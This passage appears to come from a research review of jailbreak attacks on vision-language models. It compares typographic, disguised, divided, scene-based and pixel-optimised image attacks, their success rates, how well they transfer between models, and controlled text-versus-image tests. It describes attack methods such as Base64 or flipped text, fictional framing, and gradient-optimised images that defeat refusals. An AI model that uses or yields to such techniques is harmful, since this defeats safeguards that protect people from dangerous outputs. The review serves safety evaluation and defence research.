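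Li, Guo and colleagues attribute most successful attacks on the two commercial models to a conflict between following instructions and avoiding harm, that is, to competing objectives. Their evidence is thin. They sorted successful responses by whether the model first transcribed the text, first described the picture, or simply answered. They counted the direct answers as instruction-following, but a direct answer doesn't show why the model failed to refuse.

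### Disguised and divided requests

By late 2024 the simpler attacks were failing on the best commercial models. In *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that HADES succeeded on only 4.0% of its own test requests with GPT-4o and 0.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They think the attacks failed because the images exposed the harmful content too openly and because the neutral typed prompts often led to warnings and ethical advice even when the model didn't refuse outright.

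The MML attack, presented at the ACL conference in 2025, renders the request as text in an image but disguises it in a way the model can reverse, such as flipping the image or encoding the words in Base64. The typed prompt tells the model to recover the text and places the task inside a fictional story.

Four ways of disguising a request had success rates of 96.0% to 99.1% against GPT-4o on the FigStep and HADES test sets and part of MM-SafetyBench. An attack counted as successful only if the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave the response the top score of five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much harder to attack, with success rates of 10.9% to 69.4%.

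On FigStep's 500 questions, attacks on Claude succeeded 69.4% of the time with flipped text but only 22.4% with Base64. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against Base64, though they also note that Base64 is harder to decode. If their suspicion is right, Claude's training covered Base64 but left the model largely exposed to flipped text, even though both disguises hide the same words.

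A test of MML's components makes it harder to use MML as evidence about images. The original FigStep attack succeeded 34.0% of the time on GPT-4o. Adding only the disguise raised the rate to 75.2%, adding only the fictional story raised it to 89.8%, and adding both raised it to 96.2%.

The story therefore had a larger effect than the disguise, and the story isn't visual. It gives the model a creative task to complete, so its effect looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalization. A typed request inside the same story would have been the natural comparison, but the component test doesn't include one. Even the disguise's effect may not depend on vision, since ciphers in plain text have often weakened refusals.

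MML still works far better on some models than on others. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two versions had success rates of 81% and 83% on GPT-4o but no more than 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *Distraction is All You Need for Multimodal Large Language Model Jailbreaking*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested CS-DJ, an attack that divides a harmful request instead of disguising it. They used a language model to break each request into smaller questions, rendered these as text, and combined them with unrelated photographs in one large image. On the 750 HADES requests and four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the attack's average success rate was 52.4% for single attempts and 74.1% when any success in a group of attempts counted.

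Their explanation for this, which they call the Distraction Hypothesis, is that a complicated image weakens the model's defenses by increasing its processing burden. Several tests on GPT-4o are relevant to this hypothesis.

| Contents of the image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole request as text | 3.2% |
| Request divided into parts | 18.8% |
| Parts plus random noise | 20.0% |
| Parts plus copies of one photograph | 24.7% |
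| Parts plus photographs similar to the request | 32.5% |
| Parts plus photographs unlike the request and each other | 43.7% |

Random noise that filled as much of the image as the photographs did made almost no difference, so a larger image isn't enough. Varied photographs helped the attack most, as the hypothesis predicts. But the team never measured distraction directly, for example by checking whether the same images also made GPT-4o worse at unrelated tasks.

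The increase from 3.2% to 18.8% may have a simpler explanation. A piece of a harmful request can be harmless, and GPT-4o might have answered the same pieces if someone had typed them. The typed instructions also contributed to the final rate, which fell from 43.7% to 32.0% when the researchers cut them down to a basic description of the task.

Yang and colleagues also describe their composites as unlike the simple images that safety training mostly uses. This is an argument about the coverage of safety training, and it could be correct even if the photographs do not distract the model.

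### Context and scenes

Other attacks use a picture to make a harmful answer seem like a natural part of the conversation. VisCo, which Miao, Ding and colleagues published in 2025, surrounds a request with an invented dialogue about an image. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it succeeded 3% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 26% on GPT-4o and 67% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The invented dialogue supplies much of the context, so it isn't clear from these figures alone whether the attacks would have failed without the picture.

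A more recent attack, CIA, puts the context into the image by placing the harmful request within a coherent scene. Its success rate averaged 65.1% across eight recent models in *Reading Scene States*, the highest of the six earlier attacks in that comparison.

Wu and colleagues remove the explicit request altogether. Their attacks rely on a "scene state," their term for the people and objects in a picture, how they relate to each other, and how far an activity has progressed. In the lasagna example, a user might upload a photograph of a half-filled baking dish and ask what the cook should add next.

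The team collected 75 pictures from the web and wrote a question for each. A third of the pictures show the conditions before a harmful activity, a third show it under way and a third show its outcome. Each picture also has four redrawn versions, in styles such as pixel art and oil painting, for a total of 375 image-question pairs.

Eight models gave harmful help in 45.6% to 72.3% of cases, with an average of 59.4%. Among the three commercial models, the rate was 45.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 54.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 66.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Average rates for the five styles ranged only from 57.0% to 61.7%, so unfamiliar-looking images are unlikely to be the main cause of the harmful help.

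The threshold for success was fairly low. GPT-4o mini rated each response, and a harmfulness score of 3 out of 10 was enough if the response was also reasonably detailed and served the hidden goal. Three people applied the same threshold to 50 responses from one model and, by majority vote, counted 80% as successes, compared with 72% for GPT-4o mini. That supports GPT-4o mini's ratings, though it doesn't show that a response scoring 3 would be much use to anyone planning harm.

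Wu and colleagues then automated the approach with S3TA, an attack that converts a typed harmful request into one or more scenes, asks about each scene separately and joins the answers. On requests from seven MM-SafetyBench categories, it averaged 71.2% across the same eight models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered none of these requests when MML disguised them and 49.6% when S3TA turned them into scenes. The model's protection against disguised text evidently doesn't extend to implied requests.

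The images were essential to S3TA. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the full attack succeeded 94.8% of the time in four of the categories. Without the images, its questions succeeded 6.8% of the time, the same rate as the original typed requests.

But removing a picture also removes the information in it. A question about what to add next means little without the picture of the baking dish. Like the earlier test with cold hands and a fire, this one has no version that describes the scene in words. Splitting a request across several scenes raises the same doubt as CS-DJ, since the answers may be harmful only after the software joins them.

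### Conflicting explanations

The explanations for these attacks make different predictions. If image vectors lack the features that trigger refusals, a plain request in a picture should get past the model's refusals with a neutral typed prompt. If images distract the model, the attack should work better as more irrelevant material is added. If context persuades the model, relevant material should be the most effective.

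The first explanation fits the open models of 2023 better than current commercial ones. In Gong and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 already answered none of the plain questions shown in images, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 3.2% of requests shown whole in images. Developers may have extended safety training to rendered text, or refusals learned from typed text may carry over better as models get better at recognizing text in images. The success rates are compatible with both possibilities, and also with a filter outside the model, since a commercial service can check text in an image before the model answers. Gong and colleagues believe such a check limited FigStep's success rate to 34% on GPT-4V. A version that split the harmful words across several images reached 70%.

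Evidence conflicts on whether attacks work better with pictures that distract from the request or pictures that give it context. Yang and colleagues found that photographs unlike the request worked better than similar ones. Chen and colleagues found that related pictures worked better on Qwen3-VL-8B. They also found that increasing the number of different pictures had no detectable effect on that model or on Gemma-3-4B.

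The two studies may be less contradictory than they seem. Yang and colleagues took their photographs from a general collection, so even the ones most similar to a harmful request may have had little to do with it. Their best-performing photographs were also more varied, which could have mattered more than irrelevance. Chen and colleagues generated scenes for particular requests and then swapped them between requests. This tests relevance more cleanly, but they saw a clear effect in only one model.

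Competing objectives could contribute under any of these explanations, though the scene-state results are the hardest to attribute to them. More than half of the answers to the scene-state questions were harmful, even though the model had to interpret or continue what the image showed without maintaining a story or decoding a disguised request.

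## Attacks that optimise an image's pixels

An attacker can also type a harmful request in plain words and attach an optimised image, which an algorithm has adjusted until the model stops refusing. The image may look like coloured static or an ordinary photograph with faint speckling. Optimised images are among the most reliable jailbreaks when the attacker has a copy of the model, but are otherwise among the least reliable.

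### Why pixels are easier to search than words

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations, so software can work backward from the probability of a particular answer to calculate how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change that probability. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. The algorithm adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the probability, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

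Text can't be changed in small steps, because there is no token a hundredth of the way from "bread" to "cheese". An algorithm can use the gradient to pick which token to swap, but it has to test whole replacements. Pixel values also change in steps, usually with 256 levels for each color, but these steps are small enough that the gradient remains a good guide.

Attackers also have far more possible images to search than possible texts. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that a small image, which the open model MiniGPT-4 turns into 32 tokens, has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible forms. A text of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10¹²⁸.

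Most of these attacks solve some version of this problem:

max over δ of Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x + δ, qᵢ), with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

Here x is the starting image, δ is the change to it, qᵢ is a typed request and yᵢ is the response the attacker wants. The limit ε keeps the changed image looking like the original, though some attacks omit this limit. For a model trained to refuse lasagna requests, q₁ could be "How do I make lasagna?" and y₁ the beginning of a recipe. Summing the objective over many such pairs can produce a single image that works on many requests, including ones not used in the optimisation.

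Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's parameters, which researchers call white-box access. An attacker without it can optimise the image on a different model, called a surrogate, and then try it on the target. If the image also works there, researchers say the attack transfers.

### The attacks of 2023

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tested attacks that use text. Two existing methods for optimising text got Vicuna, an open chat model, to produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of tests. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the methods were weak, the team tried the methods on an older model, GPT-2, using test cases they had already solved by brute force. The better method solved only 11% of these, so its failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

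Attacks through images were much easier than attacks through text. The team made LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 produce toxic phrases in 100% of tests. They counted any output containing the phrase as a success, so the result is stronger evidence that attackers can control the models' words than that the models would help with harmful requests. They conjectured that better methods for optimising text would give attackers the same control over text-only models.

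Qi and colleagues came closer to a true jailbreak. They optimised an image to make MiniGPT-4 produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with each of 40 harmful instructions and read ten responses to each. They also optimised a text with the same number of tokens as the image for the same purpose.

| Input accompanying the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
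|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |
| Optimised image, no limit on the change | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |

The derogatory sentences contained no advice on committing crimes, so the image seems to have weakened the model's refusals in general. MiniGPT-4 was easy to attack, though, because it already answered about half of the instructions on two of the four topics. The text search took about 12 times as much computing as the image attack and did worse, but Qi and colleagues cautioned that better methods might narrow the gap.

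A stronger text method, GCG, appeared within weeks. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong et al., 2023) compared it with optimised images on a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 13B Chat, which had extensive safety training. Given an unmodified photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the model answered 4% of 100 harmful requests. It answered 82% with GCG's text and up to 92% with an optimised image that still resembled the photograph.

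Removing the limit on pixel changes lowered the image's success rate to 64%. Bailey and colleagues suspect from the failures that the model had learned to reproduce the opening agreement to help in the training examples without going on to answer the question.

GCG's 82% result largely supports the conjecture by Carlini and colleagues. It also weakens the case that the problem is specific to images, because safety training covers text best. Images did have a large advantage on other tasks. They could make LLaVA repeat an exact sentence 100% of the time, compared with 13.5% for GCG, or copy the user's private input into an email command, which GCG never did.

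One image made the model behave as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. When the researchers asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber. They used much the same method as for the jailbreak, but missing safety data would not explain this answer.

### Images that imitate a meaningful picture

The attack in *Jailbreak in pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) needs access only to the vision encoder. Many models use a publicly available encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, so an attacker may have a copy of the encoder without having the backbone.

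The researchers chose a target with a harmful meaning and adjusted a harmless-looking image until CLIP gave it nearly the same vector as the target. They paired the image with a vague typed question about what it showed. In the lasagna example, the user would upload what looks like a photograph of a garden, but which CLIP encodes almost as it would a lasagna, and ask how to make what it shows.

The experiments covered four kinds of target on two models, with eight harmful topics and 25 repetitions of each combination of image and prompt. Three people judged the responses without seeing the inputs.

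| What the image imitated | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's vector for typed text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A picture of written words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of the subject | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| A picture with both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Shayegani and colleagues attribute LLaMA-Adapter's lower rates to its poorer understanding of images, not to better safety. If they are right, this is another case of weak vision protecting a model.

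The near-zero rates in the first row come from the same kind of optimisation. CLIP places text and images in separate regions of its vector space, and the researchers speculate that an image pushed toward the text region ends up too far from any real image for the backbone to interpret. These extremely unfamiliar inputs failed, and the images worked only when they imitated something the model could process.

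The backbone processes the disguised garden photograph much as it would a plain picture of the forbidden subject. The optimisation hides the subject from people and from filters that inspect the image, but it may do little to make the model more likely to answer. This attack is therefore more like the pictured requests in MM-SafetyBench than the static used by Carlini and colleagues.

### Failures to transfer

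Attacks on a company's private model have to transfer from another model, and early evidence that they do was mixed. Qi and colleagues found that an image optimised on one model made two others more toxic. An image made on InstructBLIP raised the share of toxic outputs from the Llama 2 version of LLaVA from 9.2% to 20.6%. But they measured toxic continuations of text, not answers to refused requests, and reported the best of four images for each pair of models. Bailey and colleagues trained one image on two models to make them output a set sentence. It succeeded 99.8% and 80.6% of the time on those models and never on a third. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, reported strong transfer to four open models.

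Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. The models had different vision encoders, backbones and training data. They optimised each image to produce harmful and useful answers, then tried it on the attacked model and on others. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and helpful the responses were, and they also measured the probability of the target answers.

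They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised against, including on requests outside the training set, but almost none of the effect transferred to other models. Sharing a vision encoder or backbone made no difference, nor did the starting image or the set of harmful requests.

Attacks on image classifiers and text jailbreaks often transfer better to other models when they target several models at once, so the researchers made one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one.

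The next experiments used the easiest possible cases, in which the models started with identical parameters and differed in one detail of their visual training.

- When the target had trained on extra data, transfer was partial. The harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, against 87.5% for the attacked model.
- When the target was a later version of the attacked model, transfer faded with further training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.
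- When the target had trained its projector separately before training the projector and backbone together, the image did not transfer at all.

Images optimised against eight of these near-copies at once worked almost as well as possible on a ninth, except when the ninth was the model with the separately trained projector. An outside attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a company's model. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the models in the successful cases as "highly similar" but have no mathematical definition of the term. They stress that their failed attempts don't prove transfer is impossible.

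They suggest that images may offer too many solutions. They estimate that a GCG-type text attack searches at most about 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, while their images have around 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible forms. The algorithm can quickly find an image that jailbreaks one model, or eight, without finding a weakness that models share. If so, better transfer would require tighter restrictions on the image, because adding more models doesn't narrow the search enough.

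### Attempts to explain and overcome the failures

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) later extended the attack to Meta's Chameleon models, which use early fusion. It also found poor transfer and offered another explanation for it.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a distinction between changing an input that all models share and changing a model's private representation of it. Suppose a network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) of H numbers and outputs w · φ(x). A second network rotates the internal vector and reverses the rotation in its final weights, so it always gives the same output as the first.

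Any change to x affects the two networks equally. But adding a change δ to the internal vector shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is a rotation. If Q is random and δ is the best attack on the first network, the average effect on the second is zero, and a typical effect is 1/√H as large as on the first, where H is the number of entries in the vector. For H = 4,096, that is about 1.6%.

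Pixels are shared inputs, so this argument seems to imply that image jailbreaks should transfer between models, as attacks on image classifiers do. Gupta and colleagues reply that each model's projector converts images in its own way, so a change to the pixels alters the backbone's internal state arbitrarily. They have some evidence for this. Among 16 open models, no two projectors produced similar vectors for the same images. Text jailbreaks did transfer between these models, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Attacks also transferred when the researchers optimised the projected vectors directly, bypassing the encoder and projector.

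The projector can't be the whole reason transfer fails, because Chameleon has no projector and its image jailbreaks didn't transfer either. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Chameleon's versions also represent images too differently for jailbreaks to transfer, but they tested only models with projectors.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the main challenge to the negative results. Its attack, UltraBreak, restricts the search much as Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended. The image has to keep working when shifted, rotated or resized, and the algorithm rewards responses with roughly the right meaning instead of one exact wording.

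The team made a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tried it on five other open models. The average success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 52.2%, compared with 6.0% without an attack. An image made by Qi and colleagues' method averaged 5.6%, which reproduces the earlier failures.

UltraBreak also adds text that pushes the model to comply, so Cui and colleagues tested that text without the image on four of the five models:

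| Model | No attack | Added text only | Added text and optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

The text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on LLaVA, but the image was essential on the other three models. One of these, GLM, is unrelated to the Qwen model on which the team made the image, so attacks can transfer between different families of open models. Schaeffer and colleagues had left this possibility open but never achieved it. Transfer depends heavily on the restrictions. Without them, the success rate was 2.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9.4% on GLM.

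The evidence for commercial models is weaker. On a milder set of requests, the average success rate for GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. All three are small, older models, and the test introduced the text and the image at the same time, so the text may account for some of the increase. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the attack tended to work less well on larger models.

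In *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024) reported success rates of up to 60.1% on commercial models. Their attack starts from a picture that matches the topic of the request and uses several optimised versions of that picture, so the picture's meaning, the pixel changes and the extra images could each have contributed to the result.

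### Whether optimised images reveal a coverage gap

Safety training on text includes no optimised images, and models fail badly on them, which is enough to support a loose version of the coverage hypothesis. But mismatched generalization also requires the model to understand the input, and there is no sign that models understand images that look like static. They do understand the typed request beside the image, and safety training on text covers requests of that kind.

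A strange pattern of pixels lies outside the safety data of every model trained on text. If refusals failed for that reason, the attack should transfer, with the same image weakening many models at least somewhat. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, the image jailbroke the model it was made for but had almost no effect on the others, which suggests a weakness in that model's particular parameters. The images in *Jailbreak in pieces* that imitated typed text were also unfamiliar, and they almost never worked. Yang and colleagues found that adding random noise to their composite images made hardly any difference to GPT-4o.

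Qi and colleagues also tested a defence that adds noise to an optimised image and has an image generator reconstruct a clean picture from it. MiniGPT-4's share of toxic outputs fell from 66.0% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as with an ordinary image. The result is consistent with both explanations, because the reconstruction destroys the optimised pattern and also makes the picture look more like those in the training data.

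Some of these attacks are closer to jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives. Bailey and colleagues optimised images to make the model begin its reply with a phrase agreeing to the request, much as Wei and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to do. But the optimised image forces that opening directly, without an instruction that conflicts with the model's safety training.

Some models may have lost part of their safety training before they were attacked, in which case the attacks are weak evidence about whether that training covers images. Schaeffer and colleagues broke models with safety-trained backbones about as quickly as models without them, and they suspect that visual training had already removed some of the refusals. Bailey and colleagues offer the same explanation for the 4% of harmful requests that LLaVA answered when given an ordinary photograph.

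Most attacks that use optimised images are therefore better classed as failures of robustness, as Peláez-González and colleagues proposed, than as mismatched generalization. They show that an attacker with access to a model's parameters can control the model through its image input, but they provide little evidence about how it treats a meaningful request in a picture. *Jailbreak in pieces* is an exception because its successful images contain a subject that the backbone can recognize. Its results are evidence about pictured requests, although it is unclear how much the vague typed question contributed.

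UltraBreak may fall between pixel-optimised and typographic attacks. When Cui and colleagues optimised the image to keep working when shifted or rotated, shapes resembling letters appeared in it. They argue that these shapes transfer because so many models learn to recognise text. Bailey and colleagues had earlier seen text and objects emerge when they trained a patch to work anywhere in an image. If models do recognise these shapes as text, the most transferable optimised images are becoming a crude form of typographic image, and the coverage hypothesis would apply to them too. Asking several models to transcribe the image would be a simple first test.

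## Comparing the same request in text and in images

Most published attacks change the typed prompt as well as adding an image. To isolate the image's effect, researchers have to give a model the same request in words and in a picture, and keep everything else as similar as possible. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 attempt this and reach different conclusions about which form is more dangerous.

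### Four image attacks and their text versions

Azulay and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and built four image attacks with text versions:

- In the symbol cipher, a symbol stands for each word of the request and a key gives the meanings. The text version uses made-up words instead of symbols.
- The replaced-object attack swaps the revealing object in a scene for a harmless one. For a model that refuses lasagna requests, a waiter might carry a steaming baking dish with a banana in it. The text version makes the same kind of swap in written sentences.
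- The replaced-text attack changes a revealing word on something like a book cover or a sign. It shares its text version with the replaced-object attack.
- The riddle attack hides each revealing word as the missing answer to a visual analogy. The text version puts the analogies in words.

Each cell in the table lists the success rate for the image version first and the text version second.

| Model | Symbol cipher | Replaced object | Replaced text | Riddle |
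|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% / 10.7% | 4.1% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 8.1% | 13.8% / 39.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% / 89.3% | 52.0% / 58.8% | 32.8% / 58.8% | 52.2% / 67.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% / 5.7% | 11.5% / 16.9% | 14.4% / 16.9% | 13.2% / 24.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% / 86.8% | 35.6% / 29.5% | 51.5% / 29.5% | 29.6% / 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% / 84.9% | 41.1% / 39.0% | 58.1% / 39.0% | 38.4% / 62.3% |
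| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.5% / 15.1% | 45.6% / 19.0% | 48.6% / 19.0% | 6.3% / not run |

The image version did better in 11 of the 23 pairs and the text version in 12. Some of the differences are tiny. For example, GPT-5.2 answered four more requests in the symbol cipher than in the text cipher.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 65 requests when the cipher used symbols and 17 when it used made-up words in text, a difference much too large to be chance. Nearly half of the extra answers were about cybercrime, where it answered 24 of 33 requests in symbols and two in text. On misinformation, it answered nine of 27 in both versions. These figures count a request as answered if any of five attempts worked. With a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% for symbols and 4.4% for text.

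Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically extend to harmful intent in images. Haiku's results support a narrow reading of this claim, since it refused nearly all the text ciphers but answered many of the visual ones. However, the researchers also describe the failure as systematic and broadly reproducible, which their table doesn't support. Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.3% of requests in the text cipher, so its problem is evidently with ciphers in general, not just visual ones.

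### How closely the pairs match

The cipher pair is the best matched because both versions encode the same words, include the same kind of decoy entries in the key and use the same prompting strategy. But a row of colored shapes may be easier or harder to decode than a row of invented words.

The replacement pairs match less closely, because the written sentences named the harmful thing before the swap, whereas a picture only implies it. The two image attacks also share one text version, but their published examples use different instructions, so that version can't match both.

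Scoring may also differ between the text and image versions. The paper's main text counts only full answers as successes, but the appendix on the replaced-text attack also counts partial answers. This could matter for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the largest image advantage among the replacement pairs. It answered the text version partially 33.8% of the time and fully 9.7% of the time. If the researchers applied the looser rule only to the image version, the comparison exaggerates the images' advantage.

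In the riddle pair, the pictures are vaguer than the descriptions. Also, a riddle attack counted as a success if any combination of candidate riddles worked, so the riddle success rates aren't comparable with those in the other columns.

Azulay and colleagues separated refusals from misunderstandings, which allows a more informative comparison. The last column below shows refusals as a share of the responses that were not misunderstandings.

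| Model, attack and version | Refused | Misunderstood | Fully answered | Refused, excluding misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, cipher, image | 45.8% | 37.2% | 13.5% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, cipher, text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, cipher, image | 20.3% | 12.8% | 61.6% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, cipher, text | 33.0% | 2.0% | 59.5% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddle, image | 25.8% | 67.8% | 5.4% | 80% |
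| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddle, text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 22.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddle, image | 12.4% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddle, text | 27.1% | 38.1% | 33.8% | 44% |

Haiku misunderstood more than a third of the visual ciphers but still answered more of them than of the text ciphers, so its success rate understates how much less often it refused the visual ones. Qwen3-VL-32B had nearly the same success rate on text and images because it refused images less often but misread them more often.

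The riddles show no such weakness. Haiku answered fewer visual riddles partly because it couldn't solve them, but it also refused more often when it understood them. If Haiku has a coverage gap, it seems to involve visual ciphers rather than images in general.

These adjusted rates are rough, because a model can refuse a puzzle without solving it, and the requests it decodes may differ between forms.

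### Published attacks under tighter controls

Chen and colleagues retested four families of attacks on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, another standard set. They also gave the five models the requests as plain text, both alone and with a harmless, unrelated photograph. The table includes two of the attacks: FigStep, which writes the request in an image, and CS-DJ, which divides it among text and unrelated photographs.

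| Model | Typed request | Typed request and harmless photograph | FigStep | CS-DJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7% | 4.8% | 29% | 60% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6% | 10.9% | 73% | 84% |

FigStep's success rate of zero on GPT-4o doesn't depend on where the researchers set the threshold for success. A success required a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge gave no GPT-4o response a score above 0.011.

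Adding a harmless photograph lowered the success rate for four of the models and raised it slightly for GLM, where about seven more requests succeeded. An image alone therefore no longer weakens refusals much, whereas it did for LLaVA-1.5 in 2024.

Chen and colleagues take the rise from the control to the attacks as evidence that the image's content contributes. It probably does, but this control can't measure by how much, because the attacks also reword or divide the request and add typed instructions. The study lacks a proper control for CS-DJ, which would be the divided request typed as text with the same instructions.

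### Flaws the researchers found in their own tests

Most of the study is about which property of an image makes an attack work. Chen and colleagues found that several of their own tests couldn't identify that property, and they document the problems in unusual detail.

One test varied the number of tiles in a CS-DJ image. The success rate on Gemma rose from 16.0% with one tile to 19.5% with four and 61.7% with twelve. The software filled the grid in a fixed order, with the written parts of the request last, so only the twelve-tile image contained them. The increase therefore isn't strong evidence that complicated images distract a model.

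A second version, which kept the total image size constant, had the same flaw. When the team included the written parts in every image and varied only the number of different photographs, the success rate on Gemma stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%.

The layout was another problem. Two ways of fitting photographs from the same collection into the grid gave success rates of 60% and 41% on Gemma. The team had not meant to test layout, but it mattered more than most of the properties they had set out to study.

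The success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0% when the written request appeared among tiles of random noise, but according to the logs, Anthropic's service returned an error or an empty reply to all 313 of these requests. The 0% is therefore not evidence that noise made Claude more cautious. The service also returned errors or empty replies to 41.5% of requests with related scenes and 4.2% of those with unrelated photographs.

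This blocking can reverse a conclusion. If blocked requests count as failures, related scenes succeeded less often than unrelated photographs (22% against 32%). If blocked requests are excluded, related scenes succeeded more often (38% against 33%), but the remaining requests are no longer a fair sample. Chen and colleagues decline to interpret these results, which seems right. Any test of a commercial service could have the same problem if the researchers don't keep such logs.

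The automated judge adds further uncertainty. A person who checked 250 responses agreed with it on 80% of them, and in one condition a second automated judge gave a success rate that differed by 18 percentage points.

### The one effect tied to a single property

Thirteen of the study's main tests had enough repetition for a strict statistical check, and five passed. Chen and colleagues can attribute only one of those five results to a single measured property, which is whether the pictures relate to the request.

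Researchers generated scenes to match each request, then swapped them so that each request appeared with scenes made for another. The swap left the number of tiles, image source, file size and pixel variety essentially unchanged, but it lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.9 percentage points.

Requests and scenes in that test usually came from different categories of harm. Swapping scenes only within a category lowered the rate by 8.9 points, so the mismatch between categories wasn't the main cause.

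The effect may not extend far beyond this model. None of the other four models showed a statistically significant drop. On a second set of 119 requests, the rate on Qwen fell by 6 points, which could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also chose their rule for attributing effects after collecting the data, and they call for a new test with the rule fixed in advance.

The drop is hard to interpret even for Qwen. Matching scenes might make the model more likely to comply, or harmful scenes on the wrong subject might make it more likely to refuse. Refusal phrases appeared in 49.5% of responses with matching scenes, 63.6% with swapped scenes and 43.8% with ordinary unrelated photographs. These rates fit the second explanation slightly better, though the photographs differed from the generated scenes in other ways. The team didn't test harmless generated scenes, which would help to decide between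 the explanations.

Either way, the effect is about why some images work better than others. It doesn't show that Qwen treats a request in an image differently from the same request in text.

### Why FigStep's results on Claude differ

Chen and colleagues report a 1% success rate for FigStep on Claude, while Azulay and colleagues report 33.0% with one attempt and 45.9% with five on Claude Haiku 4.5. FigStep dates from 2023, but it did better on that model than any of the new attacks Azulay and colleagues tested.

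Azulay and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, while Chen and colleagues tested the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attack success rates can vary widely between related models. In Azulay and colleagues' test, a single FigStep attempt succeeded 37.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-235B and 11.3% of the time on Qwen3-VL-32B.

The number of attempts explains part of the gap between 45.9% and 1%, but can't explain the gap between 33.0% and 1%. The studies also used different requests and judges. Azulay and colleagues used a majority vote of three models and required a full answer. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini with a threshold at the midpoint of its scale.

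Another possible cause is blocking by Anthropic's service, which Chen and colleagues checked for in their tests of CS-DJ images but not in their FigStep results for Claude.

The choice of model is probably the main cause, but neither study tested this. Running both models on the same images with the same judge would show whether it is. Until then, neither figure should be treated as a result for Claude as a whole.

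### Moving only the harmful words

In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) took existing sets of typed requests and moved only the harmful words into an image. In the lasagna example, the typed text would ask how to make item 1, and an image would list item 1 as "lasagna". Four sets covered cyberattacks, misuse of tools that run code, hate speech and dangerous medical advice, and a fifth contained only harmless questions.

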